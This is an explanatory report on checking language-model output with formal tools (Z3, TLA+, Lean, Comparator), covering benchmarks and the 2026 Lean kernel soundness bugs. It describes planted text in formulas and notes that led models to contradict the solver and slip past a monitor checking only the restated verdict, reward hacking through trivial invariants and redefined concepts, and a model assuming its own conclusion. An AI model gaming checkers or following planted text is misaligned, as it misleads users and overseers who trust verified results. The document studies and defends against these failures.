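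Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, measured how often a model's reply contradicts the solver's verdict, the most extreme form of this error. They gave five open models small logical formulas with Z3's result, which a second program had confirmed, and asked each to report the conclusion. Under neutral conditions, four of the models always reported it correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B got it wrong in 4 of 240 cases.

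The researchers then planted misleading text in the formula or in a note beside it, as could happen if a system takes in documents from strangers. In 295 of 480 trials (61%), the model's reply was the opposite of Z3's result. The rate was 91% for gpt-oss-20B and 28% for Qwen 2.5 14B. One of the most effective texts was a note that contained no instruction. In 57% of the wrong replies, the model repeated Z3's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion, so a monitor that checked only the repeated verdict would have missed these errors.

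Warning the models not to trust the formula or the notes reduced the rate to 14%. Planted text written to counter the warning raised it again, to as much as 43%. All five models were small (8 to 20 billion parameters), so the figures don't apply directly to frontier models. The experiment counted only complete reversals, not milder exaggerations like the one in the loan example.

Huang and Deng's remedy is to take the conclusion out of the model's hands. Ordinary code can choose it by a fixed rule whenever the verdict determines the answer. For a claim and a list of premises, the program could print one of five sentences:

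| Outcome | Sentence |
|---|---|
| The claim follows | "The claim follows from the premises below." |
| The claim is contradicted | "The premises below contradict the claim." |
| The claim is undetermined | "The premises below don't settle the claim." |
| The premises are inconsistent | "The premises below contradict each other, so the check gives no answer." |
| The check did not finish | "The check produced no result." |

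The program should copy the claim from a version that the user approved before the proof began. Otherwise the model could change "no approved loan exceeds $50,000" into something broader. The model can also write an explanation, if the page clearly separates it from the checked result.

Reporting the result in a fixed sentence doesn't correct an unfaithful formula, and may make it look more trustworthy. If the user's claim is about vehicles but the formula covers only cars, the program will still print that the claim follows. Printing the claim beside an English translation of the formula, made without seeing the claim, would at least give the reader a chance to notice that "vehicle" has become "car".

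## What can TLA+ and program verifiers say about a model's designs and code?

A language model's answer may also be a design or a program. A lock shared by two processes, for example, must work whichever process requests it first and however slowly each one runs, so a few successful runs prove little. The checker therefore has to determine whether every behavior the design permits meets the specification.

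### A lock shared by two processes

Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, print a TLA+ description of a lock that an AI agent generated from the source code of Asterinas, an operating system. Here is a simplified version:

```tla
CONSTANT Procs        \* the processes, for example {"A", "B"}
VARIABLES lock, pc    \* whether the lock is taken; what each process is doing

Init == lock = FALSE /\ pc = [p \in Procs |-> "idle"]

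Ask(p)  == pc[p] = "idle" /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![p] = "waiting"] /\ lock' = lock
Take(p) == pc[p] = "waiting" /\ lock = FALSE
           /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![p] = "holding"] /\ lock' = TRUE
Free(p) == pc[p] = "holding" /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![p] = "idle"] /\ lock' = FALSE

Next == \E p \in Procs : Ask(p) \/ Take(p) \/ Free(p)

NeverBoth == \A p, q \in Procs : pc[p] = "holding" /\ pc[q] = "holding" => p = q
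GetsLock  == \A p \in Procs : pc[p] = "waiting" ~> pc[p] = "holding"
```

`Init` describes the starting state, in which the lock is free and every process is idle. `Ask`, `Take` and `Free` are the permitted steps. `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and a prime marks a variable's value after the step. `Take(p)` is possible only if p is waiting and the lock is free, and afterwards p holds the lock. `EXCEPT` changes the entry for p and leaves the entries for other processes unchanged. `Next` lets any one process take any one of these steps.

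The last two formulas specify what the lock must do. `NeverBoth` is an invariant, a property that must hold in every reachable state. It requires that if p and q both hold the lock, they are the same process. `GetsLock` is a progress property, also called a liveness property. The arrow `~>` means "leads to", so a waiting process must eventually hold the lock.

With two processes, TLC finds eight states, one for every combination of idle, waiting and holding except the one where both hold the lock. `NeverBoth` passes, but `GetsLock` fails. TLA+ allows a system to stop at any moment unless the description rules this out, so B could wait forever because nothing else happens. Even if we assume that the system never stops, B can still wait forever. After B asks for the lock, A can ask, take it and free it, which returns the system to the state it was in just after B asked, and A can repeat these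 steps forever.

To exclude such runs, the author adds the fairness assumptions that a process holding the lock eventually frees it, and that a process that repeatedly has the chance to take the lock eventually takes it. `GetsLock` passes with both, but they are assumptions about the rest of the system. A simple lock like this one doesn't guarantee that any particular process gets a turn.

### The trace for a faulty lock

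In the correct version, a process checks that the lock is free and takes it in a single step. A common mistake is to do this in two steps, so that another process can act in between. In TLA+, two formulas replace `Take`:

```tla
See(p)  == pc[p] = "waiting" /\ lock = FALSE
           /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![p] = "entering"] /\ lock' = lock
Take(p) == pc[p] = "entering"
           /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![p] = "holding"] /\ lock' = TRUE
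```

If `Next` now includes `See`, `NeverBoth` fails. TLC prints the values of the variables in each state on the way to the violation, which amounts to this:

| State | What happened | Lock | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | free | idle | idle |
| 2 | A asks | free | waiting | idle |
| 3 | A sees that the lock is free | free | entering | idle |
| 4 | B asks | free | entering | waiting |
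| 5 | B sees that the lock is free | free | entering | entering |
| 6 | A takes the lock | taken | holding | entering |
| 7 | B takes the lock | taken | holding | holding |

The order of the early steps may vary, but no trace is shorter, because each process needs three steps to get the lock. Ordinary testing could easily miss this fault, since it appears only if B checks the lock in the brief gap between A's two steps.

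### What a pass covers

The correct lock was checked with only two processes. It is safe with any number, but some faults appear only when there is a third process. For example, a lock might store the name of only one waiting process, which gets the lock next. That is enough for two processes, A and B, because only B can be waiting while A holds the lock. But if a third process, C, requests the lock while B is waiting, its request overwrites B's, and B waits forever.

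The pass also covers only the design, not the running code. The Asterinas code tests and sets its lock with `compare_exchange`, an operation that nothing can interrupt, so the single step `Take` describes it correctly. If a programmer replaced this operation with a separate read and write, the code would have the fault in the trace above, but the TLA+ description would still pass.

### Specifications that pass and check nothing

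A TLA+ specification can pass vacuously in several ways. For example, if `Init` requires the lock to be both free and taken, no starting state exists, so TLC has nothing to explore and finds no violation. The mistake is visible in TLC's count of distinct states, which is zero.

A step that can never occur is harder to notice. If `Take` tests for `"wating"` instead of `"waiting"`, no process ever gets the lock, so no two processes ever hold it together. TLC would normally catch this, because the system deadlocks once both processes are waiting, and TLC reports deadlocks by default. But if the design also lets a waiting process give up and become idle again, the system never deadlocks and `NeverBoth` passes. The progress property still fails, which is one reason to include it. TLC can also check the invariant "no process ever holds the lock", which should fail. If it passes, `NeverBoth` holds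 only because no process ever gets the lock.

The invariant itself may be too weak. Many TLA+ specifications include a type invariant, which lists the values each variable may have. Here it would require `lock` to be `TRUE` or `FALSE` and every process to be idle, waiting or holding. This helps catch slips, but it permits two processes to hold the lock at once. The faulty lock also satisfies it if the allowed process states include "entering".

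Finally, the description may leave out an important way the real system can fail. In this description, a process that holds the lock can only free it. If we add a step in which the holder crashes and the lock stays taken, TLC finds a run where A crashes and B can never take another step. Without that step, TLC can't find the problem, because it explores only what the description permits. Somebody who knows how real processes fail has to check the list of steps for missing failures.

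### How well language models describe real systems

Cheng and colleagues tested whether language models can describe existing code in TLA+. Their benchmark has eleven systems, including the Asterinas lock and the part of Etcd, a widely used database, that implements Raft, a method for keeping copies of data on several servers in agreement. Each description gets four scores:

- **Syntax.** TLA+'s parser checks the grammar.
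- **Running.** TLC explores the description without any properties. The score is the share of its steps that occur and cause no error.
- **Conformity.** The researchers record what the real code does during test runs, and TLC checks whether the description permits those sequences of events. The score is the share of the code's recorded kinds of action that pass.
- **Invariants.** TLC checks safety and progress properties that the researchers wrote for the system. A language model adapts them to the names in the description.

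The models are from 2025, and each had five attempts per system, with the best one counting. These are the percentages for Claude Sonnet 4, which did best overall:

| Task | Syntax | Running | Conformity | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterinas lock, written directly | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Etcd Raft, written directly | 100 | 25.0 | 7.7 | 69.2 |
| Etcd Raft, translated statement by statement | 100 | 66.7 | 15.4 | 92.3 |

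GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 also described the lock well, though their directly written versions had only 80% conformity. None of the three reached the conformity check on Raft with either method.

In the last row, the description satisfies 92% of the properties but matches only 15% of what the code does. A high invariant score is therefore weak evidence by itself. For example, one safety property of Raft is that no two servers lead at the same time in the same round, and a description in which no server ever becomes leader satisfies it. A good description also has to score well on conformity, but that isn't enough by itself either, because a description that permits every possible behavior would match any recording.

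Across the benchmark, the generated descriptions violated 8.3% of the safety properties and 41.9% of the progress properties. Cheng and colleagues attribute this difference to weak reasoning about time, and they often found fairness assumptions missing or wrong. Descriptions of systems that do too little would produce the same pattern, because a system that does nothing breaks no safety rule but makes no progress.

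The properties also need careful translation. One property to check for the lock is that the system eventually reaches a state where all threads are idle. A literal translation would pass immediately because all threads start idle. If the translation instead required the system to keep returning to that state, a correct lock could fail, because two threads can take turns forever without being idle at the same time.

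Despite these low scores, the generated descriptions reproduced known bugs in five systems. An incomplete description can therefore still help find errors, though it is much less useful as evidence that none remain.

### Writing TLA+ from an English description

*TLA+-Bench* tests a different task, in which the model gets an English description of a system and writes the TLA+ specification. TLC then runs each specification with a fixed configuration file, which gives the system's size and the names of the properties to check. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each wrote 100 specifications:

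| Result | Specifications out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Parses | 239 |
| Passes TLC | 30 |
| Passes, reaches more than one state and checks more than types | 12 |

Mismatched names partly explain the low pass rate. In one case, a model's specification of an hour clock parsed, but TLC couldn't run it because the model had called its main formula `Spec` where the configuration file expected `HC`, and had added a constant that the file didn't set. When the researchers supplied the names, the number of passes rose from 30 to 56. The difficulty of the problems mattered more. Without the names, the three models passed 25% of the basic problems and 2% of the harder ones.

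Of the 18 passes that dropped out in the last row, nine never left their starting state and nine checked only a type invariant. The language models may not have caused the second problem, because the configuration file determines which properties TLC checks. But the language model writes the definition of each named property, so it could pass by defining `MutualExclusion` as `TRUE`, though none of the 30 did this.

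*TLA+-Bench* also reports a stricter rate of 1.7%, or five specifications, which is hard to accept. The researchers replaced each passing invariant with `TRUE`, reran TLC and counted the original as meaningful if the new run failed. But `TRUE` holds in every state, so this replacement can't create a violation, and something else must have made those five runs fail.

A better test is to change the invariant into one that should fail and check that it does. *TLA-Prover* (Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues, 2026) uses this test while training gpt-oss-20b, with TLC's verdict as part of the reward. Training could otherwise favor the invariant `TypeOK == TRUE`, which passes for any system. After an invariant passes, the program makes a small random change to it, such as replacing `=` with `≠`, and gives full credit only if TLC then finds a violation. For a counter that runs from 0 to N, the invariant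 `count \in 0..N` earns full credit because the changed version, `count \in 1..N`, fails when the counter is 0.

That example is little more than a type invariant, so a property doesn't have to matter to pass the test. A tautology can also pass. `lock = lock` is always true, but it would get full credit because the altered version, `lock ≠ lock`, is always false.

The trained model passed TLC on 9 of 30 problems, and all nine specifications survived the altered-invariant test. A version trained by another method had seven passes, six of which survived. The abstract states that the two counts always match, but this is true only of the main version. Spencer and colleagues compare their 30% with an average of 8.6% for 25 untrained open models in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026). That average comes from a different set of 26 problems and from only one of four prompting methods.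 The other three scored zero because of file and module errors, which don't show whether the designs were right.

### Code, specification and proof

A program verifier can establish more than a TLC run, because a proof can cover the code itself and every permitted input. The specification usually consists of a precondition, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes how the output must relate to the input.

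VERINA scores code, specifications and proofs separately on its 189 Lean programming tasks. The best general-purpose model that Ye and colleagues tested was OpenAI's o3, from 2025. With one attempt per task, it wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks and a correct specification for 52.3%, but could prove that given code met a given specification for only 4.9%. Goedel Prover V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, proved 11.2%, and repeated revision using Lean's error messages raised the best proof rate to 20.1%. Newer models may do much better at the proofs, but that would make correct specifications more important, because a proof only shows that the code meets its specification.

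When VERINA combines the three tasks, the model must prove its code correct against a specification that people have reviewed, so it can't get a wrong program accepted by writing a weak specification. No model succeeded at all three tasks on more than 3.2% of the problems.

### Why a specification needs two kinds of test

As the earlier VERINA example showed, wrong outputs can reveal a specification that is too loose. But a specification that rejects every output would pass all such tests, so the tests also need right outputs that it must accept. The same applies to inputs. Ye and colleagues print several faulty specifications by o4-mini, another OpenAI model:

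| Task | Fault | Test case | Correct result | Model's specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers written as digits in reverse order | Omits the ban on leading zeros | Result [2, 1, 0] for 12 | reject | accepts |
| Find the k most common numbers in a list | Requires k to be less than the number of different values | List [5], k = 1 | allow | forbids |
| Find the next greater number in a second list | Sets no condition on the lists, which must not contain repeats | Lists [1, 1] and [1, 2] | forbid | allows |
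| Find the smallest one-digit prime factor, or return 0 | Overlooks the input 0 | Input 0, result 0 | accept | rejects |
| The same task | The same fault | Input 0, result 2 | reject | accepts |

A postcondition that is too loose lets wrong programs pass, like the specification that allows a leading zero, while one that is too strict makes correct programs impossible to verify. A precondition that is too strict can also let wrong programs pass. For example, the rule that k must be less than the number of different values excludes the list [5] with k = 1, so a program that returned nonsense for that input could still have a valid proof. A precondition that is too loose makes the proof harder, because the program must handle inputs it was never meant to receive.

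### Judging specifications by the pairs they accept

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to Rocq specifications for 164 short Python problems. Each problem has about 756 correct input-output pairs on average, and ten wrong pairs, which the researchers produced by running deliberately broken versions of the program. Replacing a specification's variables with the values from one pair turns it into a statement about that pair. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, tries to prove the statement, and Rocq checks the proof.

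The method proves only that a specification accepts a pair. The researchers chose this because proving a rejection can be harder. For a wrong pair, the language model first judges whether the specification accepts it, and attempts a proof only if the answer is yes. Any pair without a proof counts as rejected, so a specification gets credit for rejecting a wrong output without proof, but needs a proof to get credit for accepting a right one.

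| Author of the specifications | Compile | Accept the first right pair | Accept all right pairs | Also accept no wrong pair, as far as the prover found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 | 100 | 46 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 76 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 74 | 24 | 24 |
| Human experts | – | 124 | 50 | 50 |

Experts wrote and cross-checked the specifications in the last row, yet only 50 of the 164 (30%) pass. Most of the other 114 are probably right but didn't pass because the prover failed on at least one of several hundred proofs. The models' low scores therefore partly reflect the prover's limits. Compilation doesn't depend on the prover, so it shows the models' own difficulties more clearly. Of 156 specifications by these three models that didn't compile, 45% mixed up types, such as two kinds of whole number.

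The wrong pairs eliminated none of the specifications, either for these models or for the three weaker ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that a specification which accepts all the right pairs is usually precise as well. That is plausible for short, simple problems. The prover had also already handled hundreds of pairs for each of these specifications, so if one had accepted a wrong pair, the prover could probably have proved it. But the prover never attempted that proof if it had wrongly classified the pair as rejected, and there were only ten wrong pairs, compared with 756 right ones.

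One of Claude Opus 4.5's specifications shows why tests of a specification need correct outputs as well as wrong ones. The task is to return the first of the longest strings in a list. The specification compiles, but it requires that no occurrence of the answer come after any longest string in the list. For the list ["a", "a"], the answer "a" appears in positions 0 and 1, so the specification requires 1 ≤ 0, and no output can satisfy it. A test with only wrong outputs would miss the error on this list, because the specification rejects all of them, as it should. The error could also affect a larger program. A proof about code that calls this function would normally assume that the result meets the specification. For lists like this one, that assumption is a contradiction, so any claim could be proved from it, including a false one.

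## Can the checker itself accept a false proof?

A checker is a program, and a bug in it can make it accept a false statement. Almost all the trivial proofs described so far were valid, and the fault was in the statement, the premises or the translation. The exception relied on a gap that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 found in the software around Lean's kernel.

A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of something that doesn't follow, and a fault that lets it accept one is a soundness bug. The usual way to demonstrate such a bug is to get the checker to accept a proof of `False`, which is never true. Every other statement then has a proof too, by the principle of explosion. In the summer of 2026 people got Lean's kernel to accept a proof of `False` several times, often with the help of a language model.

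### What has to be trusted in Lean

Lean translates a file into an internal language, runs procedures such as `omega` that search for proofs, and passes the finished proofs to the kernel. A bug in `omega` is normally harmless, because the kernel rejects any faulty proof `omega` produces.

But the kernel can only check what it receives. A Lean file may contain metaprograms, which are programs that run while Lean reads the file. People use them to add notation and proof-finding commands, but according to the Lean manual, they can also perform arbitrary actions on the computer. A malicious metaprogram could add a theorem to Lean's records without the kernel checking it, or change the notation so that a statement no longer means what it appears to mean.

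"It compiled" is therefore a much weaker claim than "the kernel accepted this exact statement from these axioms". Even a file with no tricks in it can compile without proving its main theorem:

```lean
theorem helper   : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
theorem headline : 2 + 2 = 5 := helper
#print axioms headline    -- lists sorryAx
```

Lean prints a warning about `helper`, whose proof is only a placeholder. But `headline` gets the blue double check mark, because its own proof is complete given `helper`. In a real project `helper` might be in another file, where nobody sees the warning. The axiom listing for `headline` includes axioms it depends on indirectly, so it shows `sorryAx`.

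Lean's manual describes four checks of increasing strength:

| Check | What it establishes | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check mark, or a build without errors or warnings | The kernel accepted a proof of this theorem | Gaps in earlier theorems, added axioms |
| `#print axioms` | Nothing the theorem uses has a gap or an unexpected axiom | Code that bypasses the kernel |
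| lean4checker | The stored proofs pass the kernel a second time | Doctored storage files, notation that changes the statement |
| Comparator with an external checker | The proof is of a statement fixed in advance, and two kernels accept it | A wrong statement, a bug in both kernels, an escape from the sandbox |

Which check in the table to use depends on who wrote the proof. The first is enough for people working on their own honest proofs. The Lean Language Reference treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, whatever the user thinks of the model. An earlier edition recommended the strongest check for proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards. The newer edition also recommends it for "unaligned AI", and adds external checkers to it.

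### Proofs that rely on compiled code

Lean can do a calculation in two ways. The kernel can work it out from the logical definitions, which may be slow. Or Lean can compile the calculation into machine code, run it, and have the kernel accept the result without checking it. This second method, called native evaluation, is safe only if the compiled code always agrees with the definitions.

The security company Trail of Bits found a bug in Lean and used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines (*A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, September 2026). The bug was in a low-level function that cuts a piece out of a text string. When the requested position was extremely far beyond the end of the string, the function's logical definition returned an empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole original. Lean could then prove that the same piece of text was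 both empty and not empty, and the theorem followed from that contradiction.

The proof got its blue check marks even though the kernel had worked correctly. The problem was visible in the axiom listing, which showed an extra axiom besides Lean's usual three. Before version 4.29, every proof by native evaluation listed the same axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since then, Lean's main commands for native evaluation have added a separate axiom for each calculation that the kernel accepts without checking. Some of these axioms are reasonable to accept. According to the manual, native evaluation is generally trustworthy inside a vetted procedure such as `bv_decide`, where the code that runs is fixed. But if whoever writes the proof can choose any calculation, every mismatch in every imported library could be used to prove something false.

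### Holding a proof to a fixed statement

In a May 2025 discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) proposed a tool that would compare a candidate proof with a reference statement and list the axioms it used. He didn't want the tool to rely on `#print axioms`, which is part of the user interface and might have bugs.

Comparator does much of this. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, its page in the directory of Lean packages, the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, built it for a series of AI mathematics competitions. The user writes a challenge file with the exact theorem and a placeholder for the proof. For the bank, this would contain the policy's rules as premises and the claim about limits as the conclusion. The other party supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator then goes through these steps:

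1. It builds each file in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can change.
2. It exports the results to a plain format, so that no code from the solution runs in the later steps.
3. It confirms that the theorem is the same in both files, including every definition the statement uses.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only axioms on a permitted list, normally Lean's usual three.
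5. It sends the whole solution through Lean's kernel again, and through a second kernel if the user has asked for one.

The third step blocks several tricks from the LongCat training run, such as redefining a concept so that a theorem with the same wording becomes easy to prove. The fourth step would have rejected Trail of Bits' proof of Fermat's theorem.

The guarantee holds only if the files that the challenge imports are trustworthy, the user has not already compiled the solution, and the sandbox is secure. Compiling a malicious solution beforehand could alter the challenge. The recommended command includes a workaround for a known weakness in the sandbox.

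Some challenges also leave a definition for the solver to fill in, for example by asking whether a conjecture is true. The solver is supposed to fill in "true" or "false" and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to that answer. But a solver could fill in the conjecture itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation requires a further check, possibly by a person, of every definition a solver fills in.

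### The bugs of July and August 2026

All these checks assume that the kernel is correct. On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released a fix for a soundness bug in the kernel. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A malicious metaprogram can exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it could also cheat in cruder ways. Comparator runs the two in separate processes, so its users were safe from the bug.

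The next bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no placeholders, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

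In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes at length from an account of the bug by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. When a file declares certain complicated data types, the kernel builds a simplified version of the declaration and checks that version. The simplified version left out a part that played no role in it, so the kernel never checked that part, and the "disproof" hid a meaningless expression there.

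Nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated bug made it accept exactly this kind of meaningless expression. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and the fix came out a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of `False` and reported it, and a fix followed within an hour. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, state that the bug could be exploited even through comparator. Listing the proof's axioms would not have exposed the problem either, since the proof of `False` uses none, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, a test made from the bug.

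More fixes came in August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists five definite soundness bugs, counting the two from July. Two of the five could also affect people who used comparator without an external checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* adds several more:

- The kernel could wrongly decide that an expression was not a logical statement, and then skip a restriction that applies only to logical statements. Nanoda made the same mistake.
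- The kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it treated A and C as equal, even where a direct comparison would have failed. Its verdict therefore depended on the order of earlier comparisons. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported this bug using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits for it. Nanoda rejects both.
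- A memory counter could overflow on computers with at least 18 GB of free memory, and an attacker could have extended this into a proof of `False`.
- Older versions of GMP, the library that Lean uses for very large numbers, could return wrong results in rare cases.

The last two faults are in software the kernel runs on, not in its logic. An error there can make the kernel's result wrong even if all its rules are correct.

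Other proof assistants have this problem too. People found bugs in Rocq in 2026 with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, and Isabelle has also had soundness bugs.

### How independent are two checkers?

A second checker is very good protection against accidents. Suppose one faulty proof in 10,000 happens to hit a bug in Lean's kernel, and one in 10,000 happens to hit a bug in nanoda. If the bugs are unrelated, about one faulty proof in 100 million gets past both.

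The calculation fails if someone is deliberately looking for a false proof that both checkers accept. An attacker who finds one bug in each checker can try to build a single proof that uses both, as the Collatz file did. Its meaningless expression was of the one kind that the old nanoda accepted, and it was in the one place that Lean's kernel didn't check. If each bug takes a month to find, the second checker adds roughly a month of work, plus the effort of combining the two bugs, rather than making success 10,000 times less likely. Strong language models reduce the time needed to find such bugs, and Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, has suggested that their availability explains why these bugs were found so close together.

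Checkers can also share a bug when one copies another's code. In *Lean4Lean* (2024), Carneiro describes lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean itself, as the first complete alternative to the official one. But according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, it derives directly from the official kernel's code and is "not really an independent implementation". De Moura says this is why lean4lean had the Collatz bug.

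Nanoda has separate code and still shared one of the August bugs. The table shows how each checker treats the four best-documented faults:

| Fault | Lean's kernel before the fix | Nanoda | Lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a data type (Collatz) | accepts | rejects, but had another bug that the same proof exploited | accepts |
| Wrong decision about what is a logical statement | accepts | accepts | probably rejects |
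| Verdict depends on earlier comparisons | accepts | rejects | not reported |
| Memory counter overflows | accepts | not affected | not reported |

Nanoda shared one of the first two bugs and lean4lean shared the other, so the checker with the more independent code was the safer choice only once. Running an up-to-date nanoda alongside lean4lean would probably have caught both.

### A smaller kernel or more checkers?

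De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the Collatz file relied on two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both kernels up to date. The Lean FRO has promised to invest in more independent checkers and more testing.

The number of checkers has grown quickly. In February 2026, Breitner (2026) counted five on the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site for testing them, and three of those were complete. A later round, which uses Lean 4.35.0 as the official version, has 36 entries, though several are variants of one another rather than independent programs. Of the 36, 27 accept none of the 97 invalid proofs in the test set, and nine accept at least one.

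A perfect score is only limited evidence that a checker is sound, because at least some of the tests come from bugs that people have already found. The official kernel now rejects all 97 invalid tests, including the one made from the Collatz file, which version 4.28.0 accepts. Some checkers also reject valid proofs. Lean4lean rejects seven of the 150 valid tests. These errors can't make a false theorem pass, but they mean Lean4lean can't be used to confirm another checker's result on those seven.

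Critics would prefer a smaller kernel, the part of Lean that everybody has to trust. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post prompted by the Collatz file, asks why Lean's kernel needs built-in rules for complicated data types and for running recursive functions. HOL Light, an older proof assistant, has a kernel of roughly 500 lines with neither. Its data types come from ordinary code outside the kernel, and everything that code asserts has to be proved, so a mistake in it normally produces a failed proof rather than a false theorem.

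The Collatz bug supports this criticism, since it was in the rules for data types. The memory and large-number bugs don't, because a small kernel also depends on other software. Lean's design also has the advantage of keeping each finished proof as an object that another program can check. HOL Light, with its smaller kernel, normally keeps only the theorem, so a second program can't check the proof unless somebody turns on extra recording.

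Lean's developers have fixed bugs quickly once they were reported. They fixed the Collatz bug in an hour, and Trail of Bits reports that they fixed the memory-safety part of its bug in about three hours and the rest in five days. But a bug may exist for years before anyone reports it. VulnCheck's security advisory *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every release of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected by the Collatz bug.

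A quick fix protects an older result only if somebody rechecks it. The official kernel needs only about 34 minutes of computing time to check all of Mathlib, and the fastest checker on the arena needs about one minute. Lean 4.35.0 still accepts Mathlib, which is good evidence that the library didn't depend on the bugs fixed in the summer.

Carneiro aims to prove the checker correct. Because lean4lean is written in Lean, he can state theorems about it in Lean, and he has proved parts of the kernel correct. A complete proof would rule out mistakes like the missing check on data types. If Lean's logic is consistent, Lean can't prove that it is, so the proof would still depend on assuming consistency. It would also depend on the compiler and the hardware running the program correctly.

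Kernel bugs are unlikely to matter for a short theorem like the one about Ana's badge. Exploiting the Collatz bug required a metaprogram to send a specially built data type straight to the kernel, because Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the error. A reader can see that a ten-line file contains no such metaprogram. The risk is greater with long files that nobody reads, especially if they come from a model that has learned to do whatever makes the checker accept them.

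### Z3 and proof certificates

Z3 is a large program with no small kernel to check its answers, so a mistake in any of its many search methods and shortcuts can change the answer. Researchers who test solvers on large numbers of generated formulas have repeatedly found cases where Z3 returned `sat` for constraints that can't all hold, or `unsat` for constraints that can.

A wrong `sat` is usually easy to detect, because Z3 can print the scenario it found. Anyone can check those values against the constraints, as with Ana, who had a badge but wasn't a contractor. A bare `unsat` gives the user nothing to inspect, and this matters more because `unsat` is the verdict that means "the claim follows".

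The remedy is a certificate, a record of the steps that led to the contradiction. For the valid version of the argument about Ana, it could look like this:

1. Ana is not a contractor, or she has a badge. (The rule, applied to Ana.)
2. Ana is a contractor. (The second premise.)
3. Ana does not have a badge. (The conclusion, denied.)
4. Ana has a badge. (From 1 and 2.)
5. Contradiction. (From 3 and 4.)

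A short program can check each line of the certificate without any information about how the solver found it. The solver can therefore be large and complicated, since a bug in the search produces a certificate that fails the check. Lean's `bv_decide` works this way, sending a problem to an outside solver and checking the certificate it returns. But it runs that check as compiled code, so its proofs depend on an extra axiom, and comparator would reject them if it allowed only the usual three axioms.

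Z3 can also record proofs, but the systems described earlier mostly accepted its verdict without checking one. Proofs for hard problems can be very large, and some of the steps Z3 records leave out too much detail for another program to check easily. Skipping the check probably matters little for short arguments. The Isabelle recheck by Zhang and colleagues found no mistake in the steps that Z3 had accepted. A recorded proof would be more useful for a long search over schedules or program states, because nobody could check that verdict by hand.

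## What does a Lean check establish for a result no person has read?

In 2026, AI systems wrote Lean proofs that were millions of lines long. Some proved theorems that mathematicians had accepted for decades, and others settled famous open problems. A Lean check of an ordinary paper adds to what referees learn by reading it, but nobody can read 17 million lines of code, so the check is nearly all the evidence for a proof of that size.

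On 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard published a guide to such claims on the Xena blog. It consists of four questions to ask about a collection of Lean code, especially if AI wrote it:

1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem as people state it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

Nine days later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applied all four to the largest of these proofs.

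### Does the Lean statement match the theorem?

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with the same prompt, and that each solution took about three hours of computing on average. The prompt asked for a full solution even if the problem was open. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 sometimes responded to this kind of request by assuming the conclusion it was asked to prove. OpenAI's papers therefore need checking, and three, none of which had Lean code, have already been removed because of a sign error.

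Buzzard counts 290 theorems that come with Lean code. For about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, so a successful check doesn't verify that theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in itself, but it isn't the conjecture, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. OpenAI published Lean code alongside the papers, and Buzzard suspects some of the formalizations weren't finished. For many of the other papers, nobody had yet worked through the four questions, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

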